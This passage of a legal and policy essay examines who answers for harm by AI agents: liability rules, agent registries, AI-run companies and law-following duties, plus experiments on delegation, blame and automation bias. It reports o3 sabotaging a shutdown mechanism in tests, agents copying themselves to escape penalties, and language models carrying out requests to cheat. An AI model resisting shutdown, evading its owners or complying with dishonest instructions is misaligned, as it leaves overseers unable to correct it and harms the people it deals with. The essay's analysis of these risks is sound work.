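| Product Liability Directive | Mainly the manufacturer | A civil court | None, because the loss is purely financial |
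| Singapore's framework | The organisation using the agent | None of its own | Advice to have a person approve risky steps |
| Idaho, North Dakota and Utah statutes | Anyone but the AI | A state court | Nobody can sue the agent |
| California's statute | Developers, modifiers and users | A state court | The company can't blame the agent's autonomy |

### How the law treats human agents

The law of agency has long allowed two parties to be liable for the same act. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US common law. The *Restatement* holds an agent liable for committing a tort (a civil wrong such as fraud or negligence) even if he was acting for a principal who is also liable.

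If a human bookkeeper had changed the supplier's account number to help the fraudster, he would be liable for the fraud. The company might be as well, depending on how closely the fraud was connected with his job. If he had honestly believed the email, he would usually answer only to his employer, because he isn't a party to the contract with the supplier and courts seldom make a careless person compensate outsiders for purely financial loss. So agency law can hold both employee and employer liable for many wrongs, but not for every mistake.

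There are practical reasons for keeping both parties liable. Arbel and colleagues describe a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart should pay if it encouraged him or ignored warnings, but it often can't know what an employee intends or watch him all day. The employee knows his own plans and can prevent the killings simply by not committing them. If only Wal-Mart were liable, he would have no legal reason to refrain.

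Sometimes a victim can sue only the employee, not the employer. In a 1995 case that Arbel and colleagues cite, California's highest court held that a hospital was not vicariously liable for an employee's sexual assault because the assault was outside the scope of his employment. If a court applied the same reasoning to an AI agent that acted far outside its instructions, the victim might have nobody to sue. But a principal can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent. A company that gave an untested agent access to its bank account could be held liable on that ground alone.

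### When one of those liable can't pay

Under joint and several liability, each wrongdoer owes the victim the whole loss, which protects the victim if one of them has no money. The victim can't collect more than the whole loss in total, and a wrongdoer who pays more than a fair share can claim the excess from the others. Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes only its own share.

Suppose someone who has no contract with the company loses €40,000 because of the agent. A court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the company, 30% to the developer and, under some future law, 20% to the agent.

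| Who is able to pay | Victim receives under several liability | Victim receives under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Company, developer and agent | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Company and developer | €32,000 | €40,000 |
| Company only | €20,000 | €40,000 |

An AI agent that owns nothing cannot pay its share of the damages. Under several liability, the victim would lose that share, and a company would have a strong incentive to argue that its agent was mostly to blame. Under joint and several liability, that argument would not reduce what the company owes the victim, because the victim could recover the full amount from the company.

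Companies may object that the rule makes them pay for other people's mistakes. In the last row, the company is half responsible but pays everything, and it can't recover any of the money from the bankrupt developer. But the company chose the developer, and the victim had no say in that choice.

The Product Liability Directive lets victims recover the full amount from any one of several liable businesses, but many US states have restricted this kind of joint and several liability. In those states, making AI agents liable could leave victims worse off. A law that makes an agent liable should therefore keep the people behind it liable for the full amount. A payment by either the agent or those people would reduce what the victim could still collect from the other, but neither could avoid liability by blaming the other.

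### Tying each agent to a person

Anyone who wants to sue the people behind an AI agent must first find them. Arbel and colleagues imagine a homeowner in 2030 who lets an AI assistant fix his slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's models and brings in cheap open-source agents to survey nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

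"Thin" identity, which is currently missing, would connect each act by an AI agent to a human principal. Establishing it would take more than good record-keeping, because everyone who uses agents risks liability and so benefits if their agents are hard to trace.

Arbel and colleagues propose a public registry of AI agents. An agent would have to present a digital credential to act, and the other party could check it within a fraction of a second. The registry could also list what the agent may do, such as spending up to $10,000 until a given date, and any transaction beyond those limits would fail. Agents taking economically significant actions would have to register, and businesses dealing with them would have to check. They think a voluntary scheme would not be enough, because some buyers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no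 chance to choose a registered agent.

Registering agents need not publicly reveal whose they are. Arbel and colleagues compare registration to a card payment, in which the shop confirms that the card is valid but only the bank knows who the customer is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly proposes a check that an identified legal person is responsible for an agent, without revealing who that person is. Under this proposal, the people or companies responsible for the agent enter into contracts, and the agent itself is never a party.

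*Law at the Speed of AI* also claims that the law can govern agents in practice only if machines can look up the answers to certain legal questions when an agent acts. That goes too far, because a court can work out years later who owed the supplier €40,000. An immediate check might have prevented the loss, though. The forged email would have failed if changing the supplier's bank details had required the supplier's credential. But the registration duty that Arbel and colleagues propose doesn't apply to people acting for themselves, so a fraudster's agent could pose as a person and send the same email.

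### Making the owner answer for everything

Once every agent has a registered owner, the simplest rule would make that owner liable for whatever the agent does. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe this as one of two routes to accountability and raise two difficulties. First, the law seldom makes people liable for what they could not foresee or control, and even strict product liability has exceptions for unforeseeable events. Second, agency law limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority, which is hard to define if the owner's only instruction was "go make $1 million".

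Both are good reasons to expect trouble under existing rules, but a legislature can change the rules, and Hadfield and Koh think it will probably have to. It could make an owner who gives an agent a vague instruction liable for every way the agent carries it out. Owners would then have a reason to give narrower instructions and buy insurance.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* raises the harder problem of AI agents that cause harm when no owner can be found. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running for years after its owner dies, or its owner could hide behind anonymous companies. The paper concludes that some agents will need a legal status of their own.

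A registry could prevent many such cases by adopting the expiry date that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, if hosting companies had to shut down any agent whose owner didn't renew it. This would not stop an agent running on a server whose operator ignored the rule. But legal personhood would not help much there either, because a court would still have to find the agent and take something from it.

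### Giving the agent money of its own

The other route that Hadfield and Koh describe is modelled on the company, an artificial entity that can sue and be sued. For this to work, an AI agent would need assets in its own name that a court could seize to pay damages.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* finds a precedent in Roman law. A slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business on the owner's behalf, and the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. The modern version would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance. If the payment agent had €50,000 in capital or coverage, the person who lost €40,000 could recover all of it without waiting for the company and the developer to resolve their dispute over who was at fault.

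The drawback of the Roman precedent is that the fund also capped the owner's liability. If an AI agent with a €10,000 fund caused €40,000 in damage, the victim would lose €30,000. A legislature could adopt the fund without the cap, so that the fund paid first and the owner paid the rest.

The paper also draws on maritime law. A court can arrest a ship that has caused harm and sell it to pay the judgment, even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Courts treat the ship as a defendant because they can seize it, without having to assume that it can think.

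O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, instead interpret suits against things as being about the legal relations between people and the thing. The practice fits their reading, because the ship's owner loses the ship and the creditor gets the proceeds. Arresting a ship also works because the ship is valuable and there is only one of it. A court that seized a copy of the payment agent's software would have little to sell, and the company could install another copy that afternoon. The comparison is useful when applied to the money or licence attached to the agent.

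Insurance would pay larger claims than a small fund could, but the insurer bears the loss, so any pressure on the owner to be careful depends on the premium. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that some participants doubted insurers could apply this pressure well, because insurance doesn't seem to have improved companies' cybersecurity much. Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistake. One clever forged email could therefore cost thousands of companies money in the same week, and an insurer that had priced each policy separately might not have enough to pay them all.

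### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues develop the corporate model furthest. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a company that people own but AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts and appear in court as a party.

An AI manager holds a secret digital key and can issue limited permissions to other agents. Anything done with a valid permission counts as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not argue, as an employer sometimes can, that the agent was acting outside its role. After a harmful act, investigators could follow the signatures back to the A-corp and its owners.

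The A-corp is also meant to provide what Arbel and colleagues call "thick" identity, so that the law can penalise the right AI agent and not just find its owner. They illustrate the difficulty with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If courts always blame Anna for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. If either twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, punishing only one won't deter the pair. So the law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. With AI agents, the law would have to identify which of thousands of copies and helpers share a goal, which nobody can do reliably.

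The proposal avoids the problem by putting money at stake. An AI manager needs computing power and other resources to achieve anything. If it gives the key to an agent with different goals, that agent may waste the money or commit a tort for which the A-corp must pay. Managers therefore have reason to give broad powers only to agents that share their goals. A-corps whose managers misjudge this will run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave, over time, like single agents with consistent goals.

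Existing company law only partly allows for this. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise some organisations governed by software, but Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, requires directors to be natural persons. The Idaho, North Dakota and Utah statutes that deny legal personhood to AI might not prevent this, since the legal person would be a company with human owners, not the AI.

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor whom Arbel and colleagues cite, argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mainly be useful for crime. A-corps would make some crimes easier to trace, since their owners must be public, but a criminal could set up a similar company wherever the rules are weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries could deny unregistered agents access to their markets and computing power. This would pressure businesses that need customers in those countries,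 but it would do less to stop a fraudster who needs only email and a bank account in someone else's name.

### Copies that escape the penalty

An AI agent that loses a professional licence might be able to replace itself with a new agent that has a clean record, which a human can't do. For this reason, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares AI agents to a "phoenix company", a new business set up to escape the old one's debts.

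Arbel and colleagues reply that copying software doesn't copy money. A new copy has nothing to spend unless the original gives it some of the A-corp's assets, which the original then can't use. An unregistered copy would also struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer a customer they could sue. If an A-corp moved its money to avoid a judgment, existing law on fraudulent transfers could help creditors recover it.

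This argument seems convincing for an agent that does business openly over a long period, but less so for one that needs few resources. The agent behind the forged email could run on a few cents' worth of computing on a hijacked machine, and losing an A-corp would hardly affect it.

A copy may also not care what happens to the original. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies how AI systems resist control, in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine", rather than itself, be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend something like self-interest to their copies.

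If that is right, threatening to shut down one copy won't achieve much, although fining a fund that all the copies share still might. But the models' behaviour changed when a few words of the instructions changed, so they may instead have no settled view of what counts as themselves. In that case, a penalty aimed at one agent could affect the next copy differently.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes making an AI agent's identity hard to replace. One approach would tie each agent to a permanent identifier and a deposit. Another would register each agent by its relationships, such as its supervisors and organisation. If the agent caused harm, its supervisors could also face penalties or closer monitoring. A new copy with no supervisor would not be allowed to trade. The second approach seems better suited to copies because someone only has to accept responsibility for the new agent,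 without proving that it is the old one.

Long-lasting records also have drawbacks. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist forever. Records help sustain cooperation, but they can drive everyone towards the few agents with long and favourable histories. Permanently banning an agent like the one in the payment case would make little sense if the developer had since fixed the fault.

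### Empty companies and absent owners

A-corps would have limited liability, so owners could normally lose only what they had invested. A cautious owner might therefore keep very little money in each one. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally if a company has too little capital, if the owners mix its money with their own, or if it serves as a cover for fraud. They also think registration and capital costs would discourage people from creating millions of A-corps, and point out that AT&T hasn't set up a separate subsidiary to deal with each customer.

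One of the cases they cite suggests that this is too optimistic. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, decided in New York in 1966, a pedestrian sued the owner of a taxi business after one of its cabs hit him. The owner had divided the business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that small assets and minimal insurance were not enough to make him personally liable. Splitting up a business is attractive when it has many similar units that could each injure someone, which describes a taxi business or a fleet of AI agents better than it describes AT&T.

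Owners could also take money out of an A-corp before anyone sues. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's might pay out all the assets as dividends and close the company. That would defeat both purposes of the fund, because no money would be left for the victim and the AI would have had little reason to protect the fund.

They defend limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They also argue that making owners pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented wouldn't deter anything. Owners who direct a wrong, or who negligently create a dangerous system, would still be liable, and the law could remove the cap if it proved to be a mistake.

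The first argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of their proposal. They want registration to become compulsory eventually, and owners won't need a reward for registering once it is. The second argument covers deterrence but not compensation. An owner who profits from an agent is usually better placed to insure against the loss than a stranger whom the agent injures. An A-corp without limited liability would keep the digital signatures, the public list of owners and the separate fund, but would remove the main reason to set up empty companies. It would also be closer to the rule for human agents, under which the agent's liability adds to the principal's.

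### Whether losing money would deter an agent

Taking money from an AI agent deters it only if keeping the money matters to the agent. Arbel and colleagues say they aren't assuming that AI agents have feelings. An agent that pursues a goal adjusts to obstacles, as bacteria change direction to avoid toxins. A fine is an obstacle if it leaves the agent with less computing power to pursue its goal. Arbel and colleagues also built an online simulation that shows readers how language models respond to changing legal incentives.

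The simulation answers only part of the objection. A model may take account of a penalty described in its scenario, but a court would impose a penalty months after the act and charge it to an account the agent may never check. Arbel and colleagues themselves require that the penalty affect the agent's goals and that the agent learn of it.

The payment agent meets neither requirement. Its task is to prepare today's 200 payments, and the company pays for its computing power. If a court took €40,000 from a fund in the agent's name, the company would either refill the fund or switch to another agent. Neither response would change how the original agent treats the next forged email. Deterrence is more plausible for a long-running agent that manages its own budget and can check whether it is being sued, as some future agents may.

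Selection doesn't require an agent to understand penalties, since A-corps that cause expensive harm would run out of money either way. But selection works through losses, which somebody has to suffer until the bad A-corps have failed. Owners could also keep putting money into a failing A-corp for as long as it made them more than it cost.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* notes that sanctions can also satisfy victims' desire for justice, take a faulty agent out of operation, or correct it. For today's agents, removal and correction are more realistic than deterrence, and the company or the developer would have to carry them out. The best reason for a compulsory fund is compensation, because the victim can collect from it whether or not it deters the agent.

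### Legal duties without personhood

O'Keefe and colleagues want to put legal duties on AI agents without waiting for agreement on personhood. The law would require developers to design certain agents to obey a broad set of laws and refuse illegal orders. Earlier legal scholars who discussed the idea tended to picture programmers translating a few legal rules into code, often because they assumed that computers could not interpret laws written in ordinary language. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this assumption is outdated because today's models can read and reason about legal texts with some reliability.

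O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments staffed by obedient AI agents, which they call "henchmen". Officials who break the law may be immune from lawsuits, so compensation claims are a weak restraint. A human official can still refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison. A government staffed by henchmen would lose that protection. Requiring AI agents to refuse illegal orders would restore some of it.

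*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) evaluates the idea that an AI agent could have legal duties without being a legal person, and finds a precedent in Spain's entities without legal personality. Under Spanish tax law, for example, an estate that no heir has yet accepted can owe tax. The law can therefore separate duties from personhood. But the estate contains property, and people will eventually inherit or administer it. If an AI agent had duties but no assets, someone else would have to pay for any breach.

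This is less of a problem if the aim is to prevent harm. O'Keefe and colleagues present the proposal as a complement to the liability of principals. A duty on the agent would give courts a standard for judging the agent's conduct, and the developer would be responsible for an agent that could not meet it.

Obeying the law would not have prevented the €40,000 loss, however, because the payment agent acted on a forged email, not an illegal order. Even a law-abiding employee could have made the same mistake. To cover such mistakes, the law would have to require AI agents to take reasonable care.

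At the 2025 workshop in Cambridge, lawyers and computer scientists discussed what that might mean. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues describe a study in which language models judged carelessness much as human jurors do. Both gave more weight to how common a precaution is than to what it costs or how well it works. By that standard, the agent might not be judged careless if few companies phone suppliers about changed account numbers, even though a call costs little and would have exposed the fraud.

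Another proposal treats an AI system as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average for everyone, human or AI, who does the same work. Suppose that people lose 3 payments in 10,000 to fraud and AI agents lose 8. If each group handles half of all payments, the average is 5.5, and a typical agent fails. If agents handle 95% of payments, the average rises to 7.75, and an agent that loses 7 would pass, although it loses more than twice as many payments as a person. The standard gets weaker as agents take over the work. Comparing agents with a fixed human record would avoid this, but that record would become outdated as methods of fraud changed.

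The workshop also considered a standard that judges both the AI system and its developer. The more reasonably the AI behaved, the less care the law would require of the developer. This would reward developers for building careful systems, but it would also excuse a developer's misconduct because the agent behaved well. For example, a developer might have known for months that its agent accepted forged emails and told nobody, yet the agent could still have followed a sensible procedure when the fraud occurred. Under agency law, a bookkeeper's care doesn't excuse an employer who ignored a warning, and there is no good reason to treat the developer more leniently.

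## Experiments on people who share decisions with AI

Keeping employers and developers liable even when their agent behaved sensibly gives them a reason to be careful. That reason may weaken when a machine does the work. Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems could diminish a user's sense of moral agency and so erode accountability. Psychologists have tested parts of this concern by studying how people delegate to machines, whom onlookers blame, and how well people catch a machine's mistakes.

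### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 Americans to watch ten die rolls on a screen and report the results. Each roll paid the reported number in cents, so participants could earn more by lying. One group reported the rolls themselves, and three other groups instructed a simple program to report for them.

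| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | About 95% |
| A program following rules | State what to report for each number rolled | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Choose one of three sets of sample reports: honest, partly inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

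A second study with 801 people gave almost the same figures, even though participants could choose to report for themselves and only about half delegated. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to deniability. Turning a dial towards profit lets people get the program to lie without spelling out the lie, as they would have to in a rule such as "if the die shows one, report six".

The 15% figure calls for some caution because the dial had seven positions and only one counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have scored about 14%. The fall from 95% to 75% is harder to dismiss, because participants in the rules group could cheat only by deliberately entering a false number. The researchers hadn't expected that drop.

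Participants also probably knew what they were asking for. A separate group looked at the three sets of sample reports, and most correctly predicted how a program trained on each set would behave. Similarly, the manager in the payment case can tell the agent to "clear all 200 payments by noon" without writing "skip the phone calls", but he can probably guess that the agent will skip them.

When people gave instructions in ordinary language, it made little difference whether the agent was a human or a machine. In a third study, 390 participants each wrote instructions for both kinds of agent. They classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and the share did not differ reliably between human and machine agents. In a fourth study, participants told an agent how much of their earnings to declare for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they told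 machines to declare 82.9% and humans 85.0%. Vague controls seem to reduce people's honesty much more than the agent being a machine does.

Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although they earned more by complying. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. A company that replaces a bookkeeper with an AI agent may therefore lose someone who would have refused to cheat. The four models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each user's instructions reduced compliance most, but someone has to write such a ban for every task.

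Delegation can also make people behave more prosocially. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where players risk losing their money if the group contributes too little to a common fund. The incentives probably explain some of the difference from the die game, since everyone gains if the fund succeeds, whereas people in the die game earn more by lying.

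The same paper cites a finding that people cheat about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person. This complicates proposals to have AI agents require staff to account for their decisions. A clerk may be less truthful about why she approved a payment when software asks than when her manager does.

### Accepting responsibility afterwards

Köbis and colleagues measured what people did. They also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so the study doesn't show whether delegators felt less responsible.

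Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about responsibility directly and found that people assigned more of it to the human when the partner was an AI. In their first experiment, 302 people imagined approving bank loans with either a colleague or an AI system, then learned that an audit had found their team responsible for discrimination. On a scale from 0 to 100, those with an AI partner rated their own responsibility at 47.8 on average, and those with a human partner at 40.8. In another experiment, with 296 people, the figures were 58.9 and 48.5. Across all four experiments, which had 1,801 participants, the human's share was 7 to 14 points higher when the partner was an AI.

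Participants also saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague. In the experiment that measured this perception, it accounted for a little under half of the effect. Participants seem to have reasoned that a system working within limits set by others can't carry much responsibility, so the person must carry it.

This is consistent with the die experiments, since someone can set a vague goal because it makes cheating easier and still accept responsibility when an auditor asks. But accepting it had no consequences for these participants, because no one could dismiss them or cut their pay. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the studies, that is, publicly committed to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Most of the scales placed the human and the AI at opposite ends, so a participant who thought an AI can't be responsible had to give more responsibility to the human.

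### When both drivers make a mistake

Separate scales avoid that problem. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) used them to study cars that a human and a machine control together. Participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian while one driver steers and the other monitors and can take over. In some versions, the first driver is on a safe course and the monitor swerves into the pedestrian. In others, the first driver heads for the pedestrian and the monitor does nothing, so both make a mistake. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

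If only the monitor made a mistake, it scored between 81 and 87 out of 100 whether it was human or machine. The other driver scored between 16 and 22. The results were different when both made a mistake:

| Main driver | Monitor | Blame for the main driver | Blame for the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

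In a study of 786 people, a machine that shared a car with a human received 10 to 15 points less blame than one that shared it with another machine, although it had done the same thing. The human's score hardly depended on who the partner was, so the blame taken off the machine was not shifted to the human.

A second study, with 779 people, compared shared cars with cars that had a single driver. A machine scored 76 when driving alone, 60 as the main driver in a shared car, and 49 as the monitor. A human's score fell much less, from 76 alone to 73 as the main driver and 70 as the monitor. Some participants rated the car and others its manufacturer, and the researchers pooled the answers, so the results don't separate blame for the system from blame for the company. The data are also from 2017, before most people had used a language model.

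Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when a human also made a mistake. If the same happens with payments, the clerk's approval could protect the developer from blame even though it has little effect on how people judge the clerk.

### Taken from the human or added to the machine?

Joint accountability requires that holding the machine accountable leave the human's obligation intact. Public reactions could undermine this if people had a fixed amount of blame to divide between the two. The car ratings suggest that they don't, because the scores for the two drivers add up to about 130 or more in every pairing.

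*Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (Noh, 2025) reports a meta-analysis of psychological experiments, which found that when people hold an AI system responsible, they also hold its users, programmers and manufacturers responsible, even if they don't think those people did anything wrong. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people strongly blame both developers and users for harm done by algorithms. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) examined answerability in bail decisions and found that people expect both human and AI decision-makers to justify their decisions.

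According to EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility*, Noh also argues that humans have a duty to monitor, modify and if necessary delete harmful systems, and that sufficiently autonomous systems share the duty to prevent harm. The experiments can't establish these moral claims, because they show whom people hold responsible, and people may be mistaken.

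How much blame each party gets varies a lot with its role:

- In an experiment with 50 people, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found average blame of 78 for an AI system and 45 for its user.
- Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019), in *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?*, found that people fault a human who monitors an AI less than one who decides alone or on an AI's advice.
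- In the first two of three studies, Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, found that breaking a norm attracted extra blame, and equally so for humans and machines. Their third study found a "compensatory pattern" of blame, so the two parties' shares may not always be independent.

The clerk could fall into either of Shank and colleagues' categories. If the company describes her as monitoring the agent, people may blame her less than if it describes the agent as advising her, though her work is the same.

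How an AI system is presented also affects who people hold responsible. PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* (2023) describes two studies, with 746 and 194 participants, of systems that warn drivers of danger. People assigned some responsibility to an AI warning system but not to a mechanical one, although they considered both tools. A South Korean researcher quoted in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* found that when people see an AI as human-like, they blame it more and the people involved less. This is the best evidence for the fear that companies could use their agents as scapegoats. If an agent explains a lost payment in the first person and apologizes, the supplier may expect less from the company. A plain report of which records the agent used would be safer.

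### When the machine can't be at fault

Courts often require a jury's percentages of fault to add up to 100, so jurors can't blame one party more without blaming another less, a trade-off that people don't make by themselves. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to an AI's share of the fault when the law doesn't allow it one. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as an AI system deleting a business's data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself. They were then told that the system wasn't a legal person and asked to divide the fault again.

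At first, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of these jurors initially assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One later gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, and another divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user, so the deployer's share fell when the AI no longer had one.

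If courts reduced compensation by the victim's own share, a victim who had lost €40,000 would be entitled to €36,000 based on the first juror's judgment and €30,000 based on the third's.

Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". Blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 judgements under a rule that the deployer should absorb the AI's entire share, but in only 26 of 95 under a proportional split. The first standard fits the comparison with an employer, who usually takes on an employee's share. Participants assigned the AI any fault in only a quarter of all judgements. The study also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI as an option both times, so some people might have changed their answers anyway.

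Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable. This would help when the AI's share moves to a user with no money, but it would not address any part that moves to the victim, as happened in 40 of the 71 cases. A judge could address that part by telling jurors to treat the AI's conduct as the deployer's.

### Missing what the machine misses

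People who approve an AI's output are prone to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. It leads them either to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it or to follow the machine's advice when better evidence contradicts it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that produced both. Eighty students in a simulated cockpit kept a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events, which involved waypoints on a map and gauges that drifted into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

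The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students working without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these recommendations on average, and all but one student followed at least one.

Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84 for the others. A company that checked only overall accuracy would conclude that its clerk and agent worked well together, even if the clerk had become worse at catching the agent's mistakes.

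The students thought the aid announced events about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in the machine didn't cause these mistakes. Reminding the clerk that her agent can be wrong is therefore unlikely to be enough. Checking is also harder for her, because the students had an accurate gauge on the same screen, while she would have to make a ten-minute phone call.

### Does having to answer make people more careful?

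In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had earlier reported benefits among people who saw themselves as accountable, in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996).

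The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights and told some that they would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. But the feeling may not have caused the checking, because careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

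The evidence that accountability helps is moderate for students and weak for professionals. This may be because pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so being held accountable by an experimenter adds little. The clerk is probably similar. She knows her manager can question her, and a sterner warning wouldn't give her more time to phone suppliers.

### Time, workload and the power to refuse

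Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that companies can expand an AI system's output much faster than their capacity to review it. A named person remains responsible but becomes less and less able to examine the work. In the essay's most extreme example, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied. The essay suggests asking which checks would grow if a system's use increased a hundredfold. In the payment case, 20,000 payments in the same four hours would leave the clerk 0.72 seconds for each.

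That argument is about arithmetic and doesn't show how long a proper check takes. Skitka's experiment doesn't either, because every student had the same amount of time. But students without the aid did the same tasks and missed almost nothing, so a heavy workload isn't the whole explanation, and the aid seems to have changed where people looked.

More time also isn't enough if the machine's design and the employer encourage deference. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, attributes the bias to users, technical design and organisations together. For example, a company could show the clerk the old and new account numbers before the agent's recommendation, and stop judging her by how many payments she clears.

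The cockpit experiments used simple alerts and recommendations. A language model can also generate an explanation of why a new account looks genuine, and a plausible explanation may make people less likely to check. An explanation could also make a mistake easier to spot, for example if it shows that the model's only evidence is an email. We can't tell from the older findings which effect is stronger.

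The best evidence on refusal comes from the die-roll study, where many human agents rejected a dishonest instruction even though it cost them money. But they lost only a small bonus and never had to deal with the person they refused, whereas a clerk who holds up urgent payments may annoy her manager every week.

Onlookers easily forget such pressures. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), an interview study, participants often blamed the human for not switching the AI off or moving to another one. One said, "You can always just walk away," but the clerk can do that only if the company lets her.

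### Courts, firms and years of work

The jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study read short descriptions online and decided alone. A real jury hears witnesses and lawyers and has to reach a verdict together, and this process could correct or entrench an odd division of fault. Awad and colleagues cite press coverage of the first fatal Tesla Autopilot crash, much of which blamed the driver, as evidence that their findings hold outside the laboratory. One crash is weak support, particularly because a false rumour that the driver had been watching a film may have affected the coverage.

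Participants in experiments also have much less at stake than people working in a firm. In the die game they could earn at most 60 cents, and nobody in the bank experiments risked losing a job. Real penalties might make people more careful, or might make them hide their mistakes, as the journalists who concealed their use of AI did.

Years on the job are even harder to reproduce in an experiment. Skitka's students spent just over an hour on the main task, and the aid failed in 12 of 100 events. The clerk approves 200 payments a day for years, and if one in a thousand is fraudulent, she sees about one a week. With experience she might learn which emails deserve suspicion, but she might also stop checking after months in which the agent has nearly always been right.

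### What a person needs before she can fairly answer

Experiments can show what people are able to do, but it takes a moral premise to get from there to fairness. A reasonable one is that nobody should have to answer for missing an error that hardly anyone in the same position would have caught. The clerk can still owe her manager a report of what she saw and did. Answering for the missed forgery is different, and seems fair only if she had five things:

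1. Evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Skitka's students had accurate gauges, and the clerk's equivalent is the supplier's old phone number.
2. Enough time to use that evidence, including on the busiest day.
3. The skill to recognise a problem. Students without the aid needed only brief training to catch nearly everything, so skill alone didn't protect those who had it.
4. The authority to refuse, at a cost that an ordinary employee would accept.
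5. Notice of what she will answer for. If the company rewards only speed, it can't fairly complain afterwards about accuracy.

Whoever took one of these away has to answer in her place. The manager has to answer for the 72 seconds. He needs less protection than she does, because he chose the conditions and had time to think about them. Vague instructions are a poor excuse if he could predict their effects.

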